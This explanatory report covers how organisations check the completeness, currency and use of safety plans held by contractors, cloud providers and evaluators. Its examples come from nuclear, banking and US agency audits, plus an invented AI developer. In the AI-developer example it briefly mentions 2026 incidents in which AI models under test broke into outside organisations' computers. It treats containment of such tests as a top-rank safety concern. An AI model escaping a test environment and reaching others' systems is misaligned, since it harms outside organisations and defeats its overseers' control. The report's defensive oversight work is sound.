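# Checking the Safety Plans of Contractors, Suppliers and Partners from a Distance

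## What has to be checked, and why inspection is often impossible

A safety plan is a written account of the hazards of a piece of work, the measures against them, who is responsible, and what happens when something goes wrong. The term also covers security and contingency plans. Organisations that run dangerous work seldom write all of these plans themselves. A nuclear site hires contractors to empty its waste tanks, a bank keeps its records on a cloud provider's machines, and an AI developer sends its models to outside firms for testing. Each of these outsiders writes the plan for its own share of the work. That share can be very large. The US Department of Energy (DOE) spends about 95 percent of its nuclear cleanup budget on contracting, according to *DOE Contracting* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

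The lead organisation is the body accountable for the whole activity. It can instruct a subordinate organisation, meaning one of its own units or a contractor, by authority or by contract. With a partner, such as a cloud provider or an outside evaluator, it has to negotiate for whatever it wants to see.

### Complete, current, followed

A plan is complete if it covers every required element and every hazard of the actual work, including hazards that arise where the work meets that of other organisations. It is current if it matches the work, equipment, people and hazards as they are now. It is followed if people do the work as the plan specifies.

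A hypothetical plan for cleaning a solvent tank covers everything it should, including fumes, fire, rescue and the neighbouring pipework that another firm operates. But the plan is out of date, because the rescue supervisor it names left the company in the spring, and the night shift no longer follows it, having stopped taking the gas reading required before anyone enters the tank. Another crew might follow every step of a plan that omits the neighbouring pipework, and their discipline would falsely reassure the lead organisation.

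Completeness and currency overlap. If the crew swaps an electric pump for a petrol one, the plan becomes both out of date and incomplete, because it omits the new carbon monoxide hazard. The two are still worth checking separately because they require different information. A reviewer can judge completeness with the document and a good understanding of the work. Judging currency also requires knowing what has changed since the plan's date, which the document can't show. Only evidence from the work itself can show whether people follow the plan.

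Two US Department of Energy reviews illustrate the difference. DOE (2008) reviewed construction safety and recommended that the department's sites check the content of subcontractors' health and safety plans more carefully against its own rule. DOE (2024) assessed the liquid-waste contractor at the Savannah River Site and credited it with thorough procedures for passing safety requirements down to every level of subcontractor. However, the contractor did not always require subcontractors' work orders to cite the task plans that identified the hazards and controls, so a worker could hold a valid order that did not cite the plan for that work. A reviewer who read only the plans could not have found this problem.

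### Why the lead organisation often cannot go and look

The obvious way to check is to visit, but the lead organisation sometimes has no right to. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage their technology, requires contracts for critical or important services to include "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". Where no such law applies, the lead organisation has only the rights it negotiated, and a small customer may be unable to get inspection rights from a large provider.

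Even under DORA, a provider may resist a financial firm's contract terms and requests for information. EIOPA's *3501* (2026), a published answer from the EU's insurance supervisor, concerns a telecoms company that sold security services to a financial firm. The company questioned whether the firm's terms and requests applied to it, because it already fell under a separate EU cybersecurity law. The supervisor replied that the firm must secure the terms regardless, but that reply doesn't by itself make the provider sign.

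Shared facilities are a more legitimate obstacle to inspection. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, does not let customers tour its data centres. It says that each building hosts many customers and a tour would expose all of them to an outsider. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, partly accepts this reasoning. Its outsourcing policy, *SS2/21*, lets a bank and its provider agree on other, equivalent assurance if an onsite audit would create an unmanageable risk for the provider's other clients. The bank should still keep its right to visit, and for important services it should tell the PRA about the arrangement.

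Secrecy can also prevent inspection. AWS keeps the locations of its data centres strictly confidential and discloses them only to employees and contractors with an approved need to be on site, so a customer could not visit unannounced even if its contract allowed it. AWS instead offers an outside auditor's report on its controls, which is also confidential. The terms on Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page, which cover the AWS report, let a company use it only to evaluate AWS's services for itself and its affiliates, and forbid sharing it with others without AWS's prior written consent. A lead organisation may therefore have good evidence that it cannot show to the people who in turn depend on it.

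Subcontracted work is harder to inspect because a contract normally gives rights against the firm that signed it, not against that firm's suppliers. The PRA warns that large chains of subcontractors spread over several countries limit a bank's ability to manage the risk. The European Union requires financial firms to assess, before they sign a contract, whether a long or complex chain would impair their monitoring, and the European Commission (2025) added a separate regulation on what they must examine when a provider subcontracts critical services. The tiers that are hardest to inspect may also have the weakest safety management. OSHwiki's *How supply chains influence health and safety at work*, a summary of research published between 1980 and 2007, links cost pressure on suppliers to more fragmented safety management. Most of that research was theoretical or observational, and the summary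 acknowledges that rigorous evidence was scarce.

Even a public authority may be unable to inspect premises in another country. The European Union's overseers of critical technology providers may inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the foreign authority, once notified, does not object. If they can't inspect, they must work from the facts and documents they have, and must "document and explain" any consequences of not inspecting. Any lead organisation could do the same, because a written note of what nobody saw, and what difference it might make, is more useful than a file that looks complete without one.

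The last obstacle is a shortage of qualified inspectors. Officials at DOE headquarters told GAO that they had focused on helping field offices oversee contractors because they were short of staff and expertise. An unqualified visitor can confirm little more than that a control room exists and that people appear to be working in it.

### Why it stays responsible all the same

The buyer remains responsible despite these obstacles. Financial firms in the European Union remain "fully responsible" at all times for their obligations, whatever services they buy in, and EIOPA adds that they cannot delegate this responsibility. Under British nuclear law, a licensed site also cannot hand its overall responsibility to suppliers, according to *Supply chain management arrangements for the procurement of nuclear safety related items* (2024), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors.

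The best argument for holding the lead organisation responsible is that it makes the choices that shape the risk, although the responsibility can look unfair when it has no access to the site. It picks the partner, sets the price and the deadline, and is usually the only party that knows how all the parts of the work fit together. The research behind OSHwiki's summary suggests that price pressure from buyers fragments suppliers' safety management. If so, the buyer helps cause the hazard. The same summary reports that buyers' safety demands work better when they are backed by monitoring and penalties and the two sides trust each other, and less well when they clash with the supplier's business interests. Letting the buyer shed its responsibility would also remove its main reason to monitor the supplier.

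### What can stand in for inspection

Six kinds of evidence can take the place of a visit by the lead organisation. They run here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Is the plan complete? | Is it current? | Is it followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation (a signed statement by the plan's owner) | Only the owner's word | Only the owner's word | Only the owner's word |
| The document itself | Yes, if the reader knows the work | Hints only, such as old names and dates | No |
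| Operating records | Partly: incidents expose hazards that the plan omits | Often: they show which people and equipment are in use | Partly, if the records are honest |
| Outside certificate | Against the certifier's standard, which may not fit this work | For the period of the audit | For the controls that the auditor tested |
| Independent assessment | Yes, within the agreed scope | On the day of the assessment | For the sample that the assessor saw |
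| Embedded staff | Yes, if they have the expertise | Yes, day by day | Yes, where they are present |

An attestation takes almost no effort to give. It is useful mainly because it makes a named person responsible, and that person may look harder at the plan before signing, but it does not show that anyone checked the plan. The plan itself is a better starting point because the lead organisation can read it and reach its own view. A recent revision date on the cover is weak evidence that the plan is current, since someone may have edited the file without comparing it with the work.

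Operating records include work permits, gas readings, training lists, system logs and incident reports. People make them in the course of the work, so they are usually the easiest evidence to get about whether a plan is followed. But the partner produces them and often chooses which ones to send. They can also be wrong without anyone meaning to deceive. GAO's list of problems that DOE headquarters tracked in 2024 and 2025 includes procedural steps that workers had signed as complete although the steps were incorrect, not understood or not done. Records that a machine makes as events happen are less prone to this kind of error, though somebody still decides what the machine logs.

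A certificate at least means that a competent outsider has examined the provider's controls. The auditor behind the AWS reports checks that the physical security controls exist and that they operate, which goes well beyond reading a policy. But the auditor examines the provider's controls in general, and the audit may not cover the lead organisation's own settings, data and unusual uses. The PRA tells banks not to assume that a certificate is sufficient evidence by itself. It expects them to check that the report is up to date, that it covers the systems they themselves regard as key, and that the auditor tested whether the controls work.

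Unlike with a certificate, the lead organisation can set the scope of an independent assessment around its own concerns. DORA allows for this by extending a financial firm's access rights to a third party that the firm appoints. For very small financial firms, the European Union also permits the provider to appoint the independent third party, which makes the evidence more like a certificate. An assessment also shows a partner's condition on a particular day, usually one the partner knew about in advance, since the PRA expects reasonable notice of an onsite audit except in an emergency or where notice would defeat the purpose.

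Embedded staff are people from the lead organisation, or assessors it trusts, who work inside the partner for months at a time. They see routine work, including night shifts, as well as what the partner presents to visitors. This is so close to inspection that it faces many of the same obstacles, and few partners will agree to it without strong reasons. People who sit beside a team for a year may also start to see things as the team does. What they learn must still reach the rest of the lead organisation. Government staff at the DOE field office in Idaho knew of 15 radiological events over eight months and told GAO that they had put them in a quarterly report to headquarters, but officials there were unaware of the pattern.

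The order is a rule of thumb that works best for checking whether a plan is followed. To judge whether the plan is complete, an expert may learn more from an afternoon with the document than from any certificate. Strong evidence can also crowd out weaker evidence that is more relevant, for instance when the file on a test is filled with a data-centre certificate but the real danger lies in a network setting.

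### An invented AI developer with 60 plans

In this example, an AI developer depends on 40 partners, which together owe it 60 safety plans. The organisations and all the figures here are invented. The 40 include a data-centre contractor, which is strictly speaking a subordinate organisation because the developer can instruct it by contract.

Four of the 40 matter most:

- The cloud provider runs the computers on which the developer trains its models. It admits no visitors and offers an auditor's report under a confidentiality agreement.
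- One evaluation partner tests the models for dangerous abilities on its own infrastructure. It will answer questions, but its contract says nothing about access.
- The other evaluation partner does similar tests on machines that it rents from a third company, with which the developer has no contract at all.
- The data-centre contractor installs power and cooling equipment. The developer may inspect its sites, but much of the electrical work falls to subcontractors two tiers down.

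The developer's managers have read about the incidents of 2026 in which AI models under test broke into the computers of outside organisations. They want to know whether the plans they hold would prevent something similar. They have three people for the job, who together work about 660 days a year. If a proper visit takes two people two weeks, including preparation and writing up, visiting all 40 partners once would take 800 working days. Even if every partner agreed and the team spent no time reading the plans, it could not visit them all within a year.

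## Listing the plans that are owed and setting what each must contain

Three people cannot visit 40 partners in a year, so they have to choose which to visit, and they will choose badly from an incomplete list. The plan register lists every plan that others owe the lead organisation, with each plan's owner, version, review date and open gaps. Its main use is to show which plans are missing, which is hard to see from a folder of received plans alone.

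### Finding every partner and subcontractor

Contract files are the natural starting point, but they leave out partners who charge nothing, such as a government institute that tests a model for free, and may omit work that a department bought on a company card. Payment records show the card purchases. Access records (door badges, user accounts, network connections) identify people who have access to the work, whether or not they are paid. After that, someone has to go through each dangerous activity with the staff who do it and ask at every step who else is involved, because engineers often know about arrangements that no contract mentions, such as a borrowed test rig.

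Two separately compiled lists also give a rough idea of how many partners are on neither. Multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the number of names on both gives an estimate of the total, a method ecologists use for animal populations. Suppose the invented AI developer finds 31 partners in its contracts and 28 in its access records, with 24 on both. Together the lists hold 35 partners, and the estimated total is 31 × 28 ÷ 24, or about 36, which suggests that only one is missing. The developer actually has 40 partners and finds the other five by interviewing its engineers. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other, whereas large partners tend to appear on both and small, short-lived ones on neither. The result is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

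The AI developer can seldom find subcontractors by itself, so it has to ask each partner which other firms the work depends on and whether the partner holds plans from them. How far down the supply chain it should go depends on the stakes. ONR, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, suggests that buyers may map their supply chains, in more depth where the product matters more to nuclear safety. The developer might trace a test environment down to the firm that owns the machines, but stop at the direct contractor for office cleaning.

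That machine owner has no contract with the developer and owes it no plan. A register of owed plans would leave the owner out, and could show no problems even if nobody had examined the machines. The developer needs a short second list of firms it depends on that owe it no plan.

### What to record about each plan

Financial firms in the European Union already keep something similar. DORA, the EU law on how they manage technology, requires them to keep a register of all their contracts for technology services and to mark those that support critical or important functions. Firms report on these contracts to their supervisors at least once a year and must hand over the full register on request. The European Commission's 2024 templates link each contract to the provider, to the business function that relies on it and, for critical or important functions, to the subcontractors behind the service.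 For those functions, the firm also records whether it has an exit plan, when it last audited the provider and how hard the provider would be to replace.

The links between the tables are the best part of this design because they can reveal that several apparently separate services depend on one subcontractor. But the register lists contracts and services, so a firm could fill in every field without reading any provider's continuity plan.

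The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives similar advice in SP 800-161, its guide to cybersecurity risks in supply chains, which it revised in 2022. It recommends an inventory of at least the first-tier suppliers that may pose such a risk, though an inventory that stopped there would miss the owner of the rented machines. Each entry identifies the contract, the product or service, the project or system that uses it, and a criticality level that matches that system's. NIST also recommends agreements on how suppliers will report compromises of their systems, and that prime contractors pass relevant controls down to their subcontractors.

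A plan register can borrow these fields and add the ones that concern the plan itself:

- the plan's title, the work it covers and the place where that work happens
- the partner, the plan's owner there, and the subcontractors on which the plan relies
- the worst harm that a failure could cause, and the rank that follows from it
- the contract term that makes the plan due, with the edition of any outside rule it cites
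- the version held, the date when someone last compared it with the work, and the next review date
- the evidence that the lead organisation can obtain
- the person in the lead organisation who reads the plan, and the gaps still open

The version field should show what the lead organisation holds. If the column is headed "Plan in place?", someone who has only heard that a plan exists may answer yes. It is safer to record whether the team has requested, received or read each plan, and to include any refusals.

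### Ranking by the harm a failure would cause

ONR ranks parts of a nuclear plant in two steps, and the method adapts well to plans. It first sorts the plant's safety functions. Category A functions play a principal role in nuclear safety, Category B functions make a significant contribution, and Category C covers the rest. It then sorts equipment by how much those functions depend on it. Class 1 equipment is a principal means of fulfilling a Category A function. Class 2 equipment either contributes significantly to a Category A function or is a principal means of fulfilling a Category B one, and Class 3 is everything else that contributes. The class affects how closely ONR looks. For the strength of metal components, for example, ONR expects to be involved with all Class 1 components, a sample of Class 2 and a smaller sample of Class 3.

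A plan register can sort harms instead of functions. For the AI developer, Category A might cover deaths and irreversible damage to outsiders. Category B might cover serious harm from which people or the company can recover, and Category C anything less. A plan is in Class 1 if it is a main safeguard against a Category A harm. It is in Class 2 if it contributes significantly to preventing a Category A harm or is a main safeguard against a Category B harm. All other plans are in Class 3.

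This ranking leaves out likelihood because an estimate of likelihood usually assumes that the plan works. If the developer ranks a test environment low because a model is very unlikely to escape from it, the ranking depends on the containment plan that the developer has yet to check. ONR's list of items that warrant its close involvement includes pressure components whose failure the safety argument treats as too unlikely to consider. If that argument is wrong, the plant has no provision for the failure.

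Ranking plans by worst harm could put half the register at the top, because almost any physical work can kill someone. The second step helps here, because many plans only support a safeguard that another plan provides. Contract price is a poor substitute for either step, since a small testing contract can be more dangerous than a large hosting contract.

Suppose the developer puts 9 of its 60 plans in Class 1, 18 in Class 2 and 33 in Class 3. Each year it allows 25 working days for each Class 1 plan, 10 for each Class 2 plan and two for each Class 3 plan. The 25 days cover a 20-day visit and five days of reading, or gathering other evidence if the partner admits no visitors. The total is 225 + 180 + 66 = 471 days, which leaves 189 of the team's 660 days for maintaining the register, following up on gaps and dealing with unexpected problems. Three rows of the register follow, with the fields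 running down the page.

| Field | Evaluation partner | Data-centre contractor | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Containment of cyber tests | Electrical isolation during power and cooling work | Continuity of the training computers |
| Relies on | Owner of the rented machines | Two tiers of electrical subcontractors | Unknown |
| Worst harm | A model under test breaks into an outside organisation | A worker dies from an electric shock | The company loses weeks of training |
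| Rank | Category A, Class 1 | Category A, Class 1 | Category B, Class 2 |
| Basis of the duty | Testing agreement, silent on subcontractors | Contract with a flow-down clause | Hosting contract |
| Plan's owner | Head of testing | Site safety manager | Unknown |
| Version held | Version 2, 14 May 2026 | Version 6, 3 February 2026 | Undated summary |
| Last compared with the work | Never | 20 April 2026 | Never |
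| Next review | Before the next round of tests | February 2027 | Contract renewal, March 2027 |
| Evidence available | Answers to questions | Site visits, work permits | Auditor's report, in confidence |
| Reader | Security engineer | Outside electrical engineer | Infrastructure engineer |
| Open gaps | No plan from the machine owner; no duty to report changes | Second-tier subcontracts not seen | Full plan not received |

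The evaluation partner's row is the most worrying because it combines the highest category of harm with the weakest evidence. The developer would probably start there, although the contractor's site is much easier to visit.

### Who keeps the list

One named person should keep the register, with a deputy who can take over. It makes sense for that person to be in the safety team, and for the purchasing department, which hears about new partners first, to notify the team before anyone signs. Purchasing is less suited to keeping the register itself because it also has to get a good price, and ONR warns of tension between safety performance and the drive for commercial efficiency. If the finance department also refuses to pay new suppliers that aren't in the register, a missed notification will be discovered when the first invoice arrives. Partners who work for free need a different check, such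 as a rule that nobody gives them an account or a badge until they have an entry.

Each plan's reader has to understand it, but the keeper doesn't have to understand every plan. ONR uses the term "intelligent customer" for an organisation that knows what work it needs, can specify it, and can supervise and technically review the result. In a nuclear supply chain, ONR expects the licensed site to keep that ability in-house. An organisation that hires consultants to write its requirements and others to read the plans may have nobody left who can tell whether either group did well.

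### Writing the duty into the contract

The lead organisation should settle what each plan must contain before it signs, when it has the most bargaining power. The minimum contents are usually the scope of the work, its hazards, the measures against them, the people responsible, the points at which work must stop, and emergency arrangements. The plan should also name the subcontractors involved and describe the hazards where their work meets that of others.

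These requirements need to be specific enough for a plan to fail them. Almost any plan would meet a requirement for "adequate network controls". The reader has something to check if the plan must instead list every route from the test environment to the internet, name the person who can close each one, and state how long that takes.

A flow-down clause obliges a contractor to impose the same requirement on its own subcontractors. The requirement reaches the third tier only if the first and second tiers both pass it on, and the lead organisation may never hear of it if one of them doesn't. The lead organisation can ask for a copy of the relevant page of each subcontract, with the prices blacked out, and require the contractor to get its consent before appointing anyone to Class 1 work. For the most critical nuclear components, ONR describes a stronger arrangement in which the buyer has the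 right to join the contractor's approval and audits of its subcontractors at any level, and the contractor must announce each audit in advance so the buyer can attend.

When a contract clause refers to an outside rule, somebody else can change what the clause requires. In August 2026 the US Department of Energy revised 46 of the directives that govern its laboratories and sites and cancelled four others. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking the department's inspector general to examine concerns that the changes weaken safety protections and end standardised reporting of incidents and injuries. The department maintains that it is modernising its operations. A buyer can avoid such sudden changes by naming a particular edition of a rule, but its contract will slowly go out of date. For Class 1 plans it seems safer to write the essential requirements into the contract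 in full and cite the outside rule as well.

The contract should also give the lead organisation a right to records. ONR expects buyers to list the records they need in the contract and to have suppliers make them as the work happens, since records reconstructed afterwards are weaker evidence. For critical components, it also expects arrangements for transferring records from a contractor that becomes unwilling or unable to keep them. An AI developer might need such arrangements more than a nuclear site does, because a small evaluation firm could close and delete its logs within a month.

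Finally, the partner should have a duty to report changes. ONR expects suppliers to tell the buyer when their ability, or their own suppliers' ability, to fulfil the contract changes. It also expects the buyer to authorise changes to the specification, design or contract before anyone carries them out. For a safety plan, the contract can separate changes that need consent beforehand from those that need only prompt notice, because a partner that has to seek consent for everything will probably start deciding for itself what counts as a change. A new subcontractor or a new internet connection in a test environment would need consent, while a new telephone number for the duty manager would need only notice.

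### What ONR expects of the buyer at the head of the chain

Many of these terms come from ONR's guide NS-TAST-GD-077, which the regulator last revised in July 2024. The guide does not itself create legal requirements. It sets out nine expectations of the buyer, which cover a purchase from the first strategy to the lessons learned.

Before choosing a supplier, the buyer should have a purchasing strategy that supports the site's safety case (the documented demonstration that the plant is safe) and enough expertise to be an intelligent customer. It should then write a specification that describes the item or service, meets the needs of the safety case and sets the level of quality assurance. ONR regards this as one of the most important steps, because even a capable supplier will struggle to deliver what the specification leaves out. The buyer should also make sure bidders know whether their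 product is a principal means of keeping the plant safe, because an electrical subcontractor that knows its switch protects a reactor's cooling system has reason to take a small defect more seriously.

ONR expects the buyer to confirm, before placing the contract, that the supplier has the skills, capacity and culture to do the work, and that its quality arrangements suit the safety significance of the item. ONR also expects certificates from accredited bodies, but wants the buyer to remain free to evaluate any level of the supply chain directly. Every contract should state that right of access.

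During the work, the main tool is the quality plan, which sets out every step of the job in order. The supplier writes it and the buyer agrees to it before work starts. The buyer, an independent inspector and sometimes the regulator can insert hold points, where work stops until the named party releases it, and witness points, where that party may watch. This suits a distant lead organisation, which can control a few decisive moments without watching the whole job. The AI developer could put a hold point just before an evaluation partner connects a test environment to the internet, and ask for the network settings before releasing the work.

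The remaining expectations deal with what goes wrong. Suppliers should identify departures from the specification and refer them to the people responsible for the design. The buyer should consider the combined effect of these departures, because some that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. It should make more checks when a supplier's work falls short, and may make fewer after a consistently good record. It should also guard against counterfeit and fraudulent parts, and share what it learns with its suppliers and the wider industry. ONR also suggests that contracts explicitly allow suppliers to take safety concerns straight to the regulator without penalty, so those furthest from the buyer can report a concern without going through the companies in between.

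All this assumes a powerful buyer. A nuclear site has a licence to protect, a regulator backing it and suppliers that want its business, but an AI developer may have to bargain with a large cloud provider for each term.

### What California and the European Union require of AI developers

AI developers have their own safety duties, but these do not necessarily cover their partners' plans. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places most of its requirements on large frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks and how it protects the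 weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of unreleased models from theft or tampering. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

SB 53 does not require an evaluation partner or a cloud provider to write a safety plan, or a developer to collect one. A developer could accurately describe its use of outside evaluators without knowing how any of them connect their test machines to the internet. The duty to protect weights comes closer to requiring a developer to collect a plan, because a developer that gives a partner a copy of its weights can hardly follow its own published security measures without knowing how the partner guards that copy.

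Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security covers models that pose systemic risks, roughly the most capable ones. Signatories commit to a safety framework, risk assessments, security measures and reports of serious incidents, and to independent outside evaluations unless an exception applies. The AI Act itself requires developers of these models to secure the models' physical infrastructure, which can mean a cloud provider's buildings.

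One of the code's security measures is an internal registry of all the devices and locations that store unreleased model weights. This is the closest thing to a plan register in either SB 53 or the code, and it would include a partner that holds a copy of the weights. But many evaluators test a model over a network connection while the weights stay with the developer. Their test environment would not belong in the registry, even though the model's actions could reach other people's computers from there. Neither text requires a list of these environments, so the developer has to cover them through its contracts.

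### How registers fail

Three audits of US government agencies show what happens to lists and files of this kind in ordinary use. They covered contract files, computer systems and plans to hire small businesses, not safety plans, so they can't show how often safety plans go missing. But the habits they describe would damage a plan register too.

The first concerns the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages the US government's buildings. Its inspector general examined 11 closed contracts, one from each former region of the buildings service. MeriTalk reported in November 2026 that all 11 files in the official system were incomplete. After the auditors asked for records, staff added 956 documents, an average of 87 per file, but still could not find some others. The auditors warned that the sample does not support conclusions about all the agency's contracts.

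Much of the missing paperwork seems to have been kept outside the official system, which contracting officers found slow and awkward. They stored documents on network drives, in Google Drive or in their email. FedScoop's *Government's landlord scrutinized for its handling of sensitive contracting information* adds that the buildings service lost 49 percent of its acquisition staff in 2025, and that many of them left incomplete files. The central team stopped reviewing contract files after a reorganisation, and staff used the mandatory checklist inconsistently. A plan register could fail in the same way if it is harder to use than a shared folder and depends on people who leave.

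A list compiled because an auditor asked for it is a related warning sign. The same buildings service could not produce a list of the building studies it had commissioned from consultants. According to Facilities Dive, it put one together on request, and the result appeared incomplete and contained duplicates. In another case, GSA had not maintained its inventory of geographic data for two years. MeriTalk's *GSA Watchdog Finds Recurring Gaps in Geospatial Data Compliance* reports that an update during the audit added 528 entries, a 22 percent increase. A lead organisation can test itself by rebuilding part of its register from scratch each year and counting the differences.

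The Department of Energy's problem in 2026 was with the requirements themselves. The accounting firm KPMG carried out the audit published as the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026). Edwards (2026), in *Audit Identifies 8 Improvement Areas in DOE Cybersecurity & IT Governance Program*, reports that KPMG found outdated contracts, policies and requirements affecting the standard terms for prime contractors and subcontractors. A flow-down clause makes this worse because it passes the old terms on to subcontractors. The department also lacked a comprehensive inventory of its information systems and needed to do more to verify the data its own offices submitted. It accepted all 11 recommendations. The DOE Office of Inspector General found no significant departure from auditing standards in KPMG's work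 but gave no opinion on the programme.

The third audit shows that a document can arrive on time and still be uninformative. GAO's *Small Business Subcontracting*, from 2020, examined 26 contracts at four agencies that required large companies to have plans for hiring small ones. For 14 of the 26, contracting officers did not ensure that the companies submitted the required progress reports. In some cases they accepted reports whose goals differed from those in the approved plan, without recording why. The sample was again too selective to generalise from. The Small Business Administration, which was supposed to review the companies' compliance, could document almost none of its reviews for 2016 to 2018.

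To fix this, NASA told its purchasing offices to check every year that reports arrive on time and that their goals match the approved plan. The Defense Logistics Agency introduced a checklist that requires officers to reject a report if the goals don't match. A plan register needs the same rule, with the reader closing an entry only after comparing the partner's new version with the last one and with the contract.

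### When a buyer's demands improve safety, and when its prices undo them

Even with a well-kept register and a strict contract, the results depend on how suppliers respond. The research review that OSHwiki summarises found a limited number of cases in which buyers' demands had improved suppliers' safety. Buyers had used safety standards to choose contractors, asked for certificates of competence, or required risk assessments on sites that several contractors shared. A key feature of these cases was that the buyer also supervised the supplier, so a contract clause probably achieves little if the buyer doesn't follow it up.

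The review found that buyers' voluntary attempts were relatively uncommon and occurred mostly where the supplier's safety affected delivery of the service the buyer wanted. The best examples came from settings with social, political or regulatory pressure. Such pressure also makes cooperative relationships more likely, as does a long history of working well together. Suppliers pay less attention when they think little will happen to them if they don't comply.

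Price can undermine the safety requirements in the same contract. The review found that a buyer can run a safety programme while its own demands on cost and delivery cause harm. The data-centre contractor in the invented example might pass down a strict rule on electrical isolation together with a deadline that leaves no time to isolate anything. The subcontractor's crew then has to break one of them, and only the deadline will be checked.

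The evidence is too weak to show how much a given price cut reduces safety, but the lead organisation can still take precautions in the contract terms it sets. It can pay for the safety work as a separate item, with a fixed sum that bidders may not reduce, so that no one can win the contract by leaving that work out. It can also have the person who reads the plan check, before the contract is signed, that the deadline allows time for the plan's steps.

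## Checking that a plan is complete

A reader can quickly tell whether a plan looks thorough, but noticing what is missing is much harder. Reading from cover to cover doesn't help much, because the reader follows the author's outline, which doesn't show what the author left out. Going through the plan three times works better, comparing it with something different each time.

| Pass | What to compare the plan with | Who does it | When a subject expert is needed |
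|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | The contents that the contract requires | Two trained readers, separately | To write the checklist |
| Work | A step-by-step description of the job | Someone who has done similar work, with people who know this job | Always in Class 1; elsewhere, if the reader can't predict the main hazards |
| Boundary | The plans of neighbouring organisations | The lead organisation, with people from both sides | For any hazard that crosses the boundary |

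This order saves expert time, because a reader who finds during the checklist pass that something vital is missing can return the plan before an expert has spent a day on it. The invented AI developer allows five reading days for a Class 1 plan, and might spend half a day on the checklist, three days on the work and a day and a half on the boundaries. Many Class 3 plans would get only the checklist pass and a short conversation with an engineer.

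### Looking for the required elements

The checklist pass needs care more than expertise. For each required element, the reader writes down the page where it appears and answers "yes", "partly" or "no". A heading alone doesn't count. If the emergency section contains only a promise to make suitable arrangements, the answer is "no".

Two people should check the plan separately and then compare answers, because a disagreement usually means that the plan or the requirement is ambiguous. The partner should see the draft findings before they become final, since an element that seems to be missing is sometimes in another document that the partner didn't send.

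Deciding what to do with the answers is harder. Suppose the AI developer applies a checklist of 20 elements to the containment plans of its two evaluation partners. Plan A, from the partner that owns its infrastructure, has 18 of the 20. It lacks isolation checks, which confirm before each test that the model cannot reach the internet, and incident notification, which sets out who tells the developer when something goes wrong. Plan B, from the partner that rents its machines, has only 15, but the missing five are a glossary, an organisation chart, a revision history, a list of references and a template for training records.

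Plan A scores 90 percent and plan B scores 75 percent. A manager with a pass mark of 80 percent would approve plan A and reject plan B. But under plan A a model could get onto the internet without anyone noticing, and even if someone did notice, nobody would have instructions to tell the developer. The partner behind plan B could fix all five omissions in a day or two.

The percentage is misleading because it lets minor elements make up for vital ones. Weights only partly solve this. If each vital element counts for *w* points and every other element for one, plan A loses 2*w* points and plan B loses 5, so plan B scores higher only if *w* is greater than 2.5. With a weight of three, plan B is narrowly ahead. But if it lacked two more minor elements, it would lose seven points to plan A's six and fall behind again. If 14 of the 20 elements are minor, a vital element needs a weight above 14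 to ensure that missing it always loses more points than missing all the minor ones. At that point, it would be simpler to compare plans first by how many vital elements they lack.

The simple rule is to mark a few elements as must-haves and fail any plan that lacks one, whatever its total. "Partly" counts as "no" for these elements. Plan A fails, and plan B passes with five corrections to make. The total is still useful for deciding which passing plan needs the most work.

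An element is a must-have if its absence alone could let the worst harm happen, or could stop the lead organisation from learning about it. Five or six out of 20 seems reasonable. If the list keeps growing, every plan will fail the check and managers will start granting exceptions. The developer should settle the list before any plans arrive, while nobody has a favourite partner to protect.

### How US agencies' plans compared with FEMA's list

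The US government's continuity plans have been through a large review of this kind. These plans set out how an agency would keep working after an attack, a storm or the loss of its building. In 1999 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued guidance on eight topics the plans should cover, including essential functions, orders of succession, alternative offices and exercises.

For GAO's *Continuity of Operations* (2004), analysts turned the guidance into 34 questions and applied them to 34 headquarters plans in place in October 2002. Several analysts read each plan independently and then agreed on an answer of "yes", "partially" or "no" to each question. They showed the results to the agencies, which could supply more documents.

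None of the 34 plans met all of the guidance, and three of the 23 largest civilian agencies had no plan almost three years after the deadline. The plans did best on elements that someone could write at a desk, and much worse on those that required someone to go and check. For example, 31 plans described the order of succession by job title. Although 24 documented an alternative office, only two showed that it had enough space and equipment for the staff who would move there.

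The answers on essential functions show the limits of a checklist. Most plans got a "yes" for identifying these functions, but naming any at all was enough. The number per plan ranged from 3 to 399. One department listed writing speeches for its Secretary but left out nine of its ten programmes with a high impact on the public. GAO could spot such omissions because the White House budget office had listed the high-impact programmes in 1999, when agencies were preparing their computers for the year 2000. Across all the agencies, the plans left out 20 of the 38 programmes on that list. A lead organisation may have similar lists from an insurance claim or an old audit, and comparing them with a plan takes little effort.

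The plans also covered dependence on other organisations poorly. In 19 of the 34, the analysts found no sign that the agency had tried to identify what it needed from others. Six agencies that make or collect payments didn't mention the Treasury, which handles payments for most of the government.

GAO attributed much of this to FEMA's limited guidance and oversight. FEMA had given agencies no criteria for choosing essential functions. Its 1999 assessment relied on agencies' own survey answers and some interviews, and FEMA never checked whether individual agencies had fixed the problems. GAO recommended that agencies without plans write them by May 2004 and that FEMA ensure agencies correct the known gaps. It also recommended that FEMA's future assessments include independent verification and a review of essential functions and dependencies.

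GAO's *Continuity of Operations* (2005) repeated the review on 45 plans in place in May 2004. Of these, 35 came from the agencies in the earlier review, so the results can be compared.

| Element fully met | 2002 (34 plans) | 2004 (35 plans) |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that must continue in all circumstances | 14 | 28 |
| Rules for settling questions about succession | 14 | 28 |
| Joint exercises with other agencies | 1 | 25 |
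| Priorities among essential functions | 13 | 14 |
| Dependencies on other organisations | 6 | 8 |
| Enough space and equipment at the alternative office | 2 | 3 |

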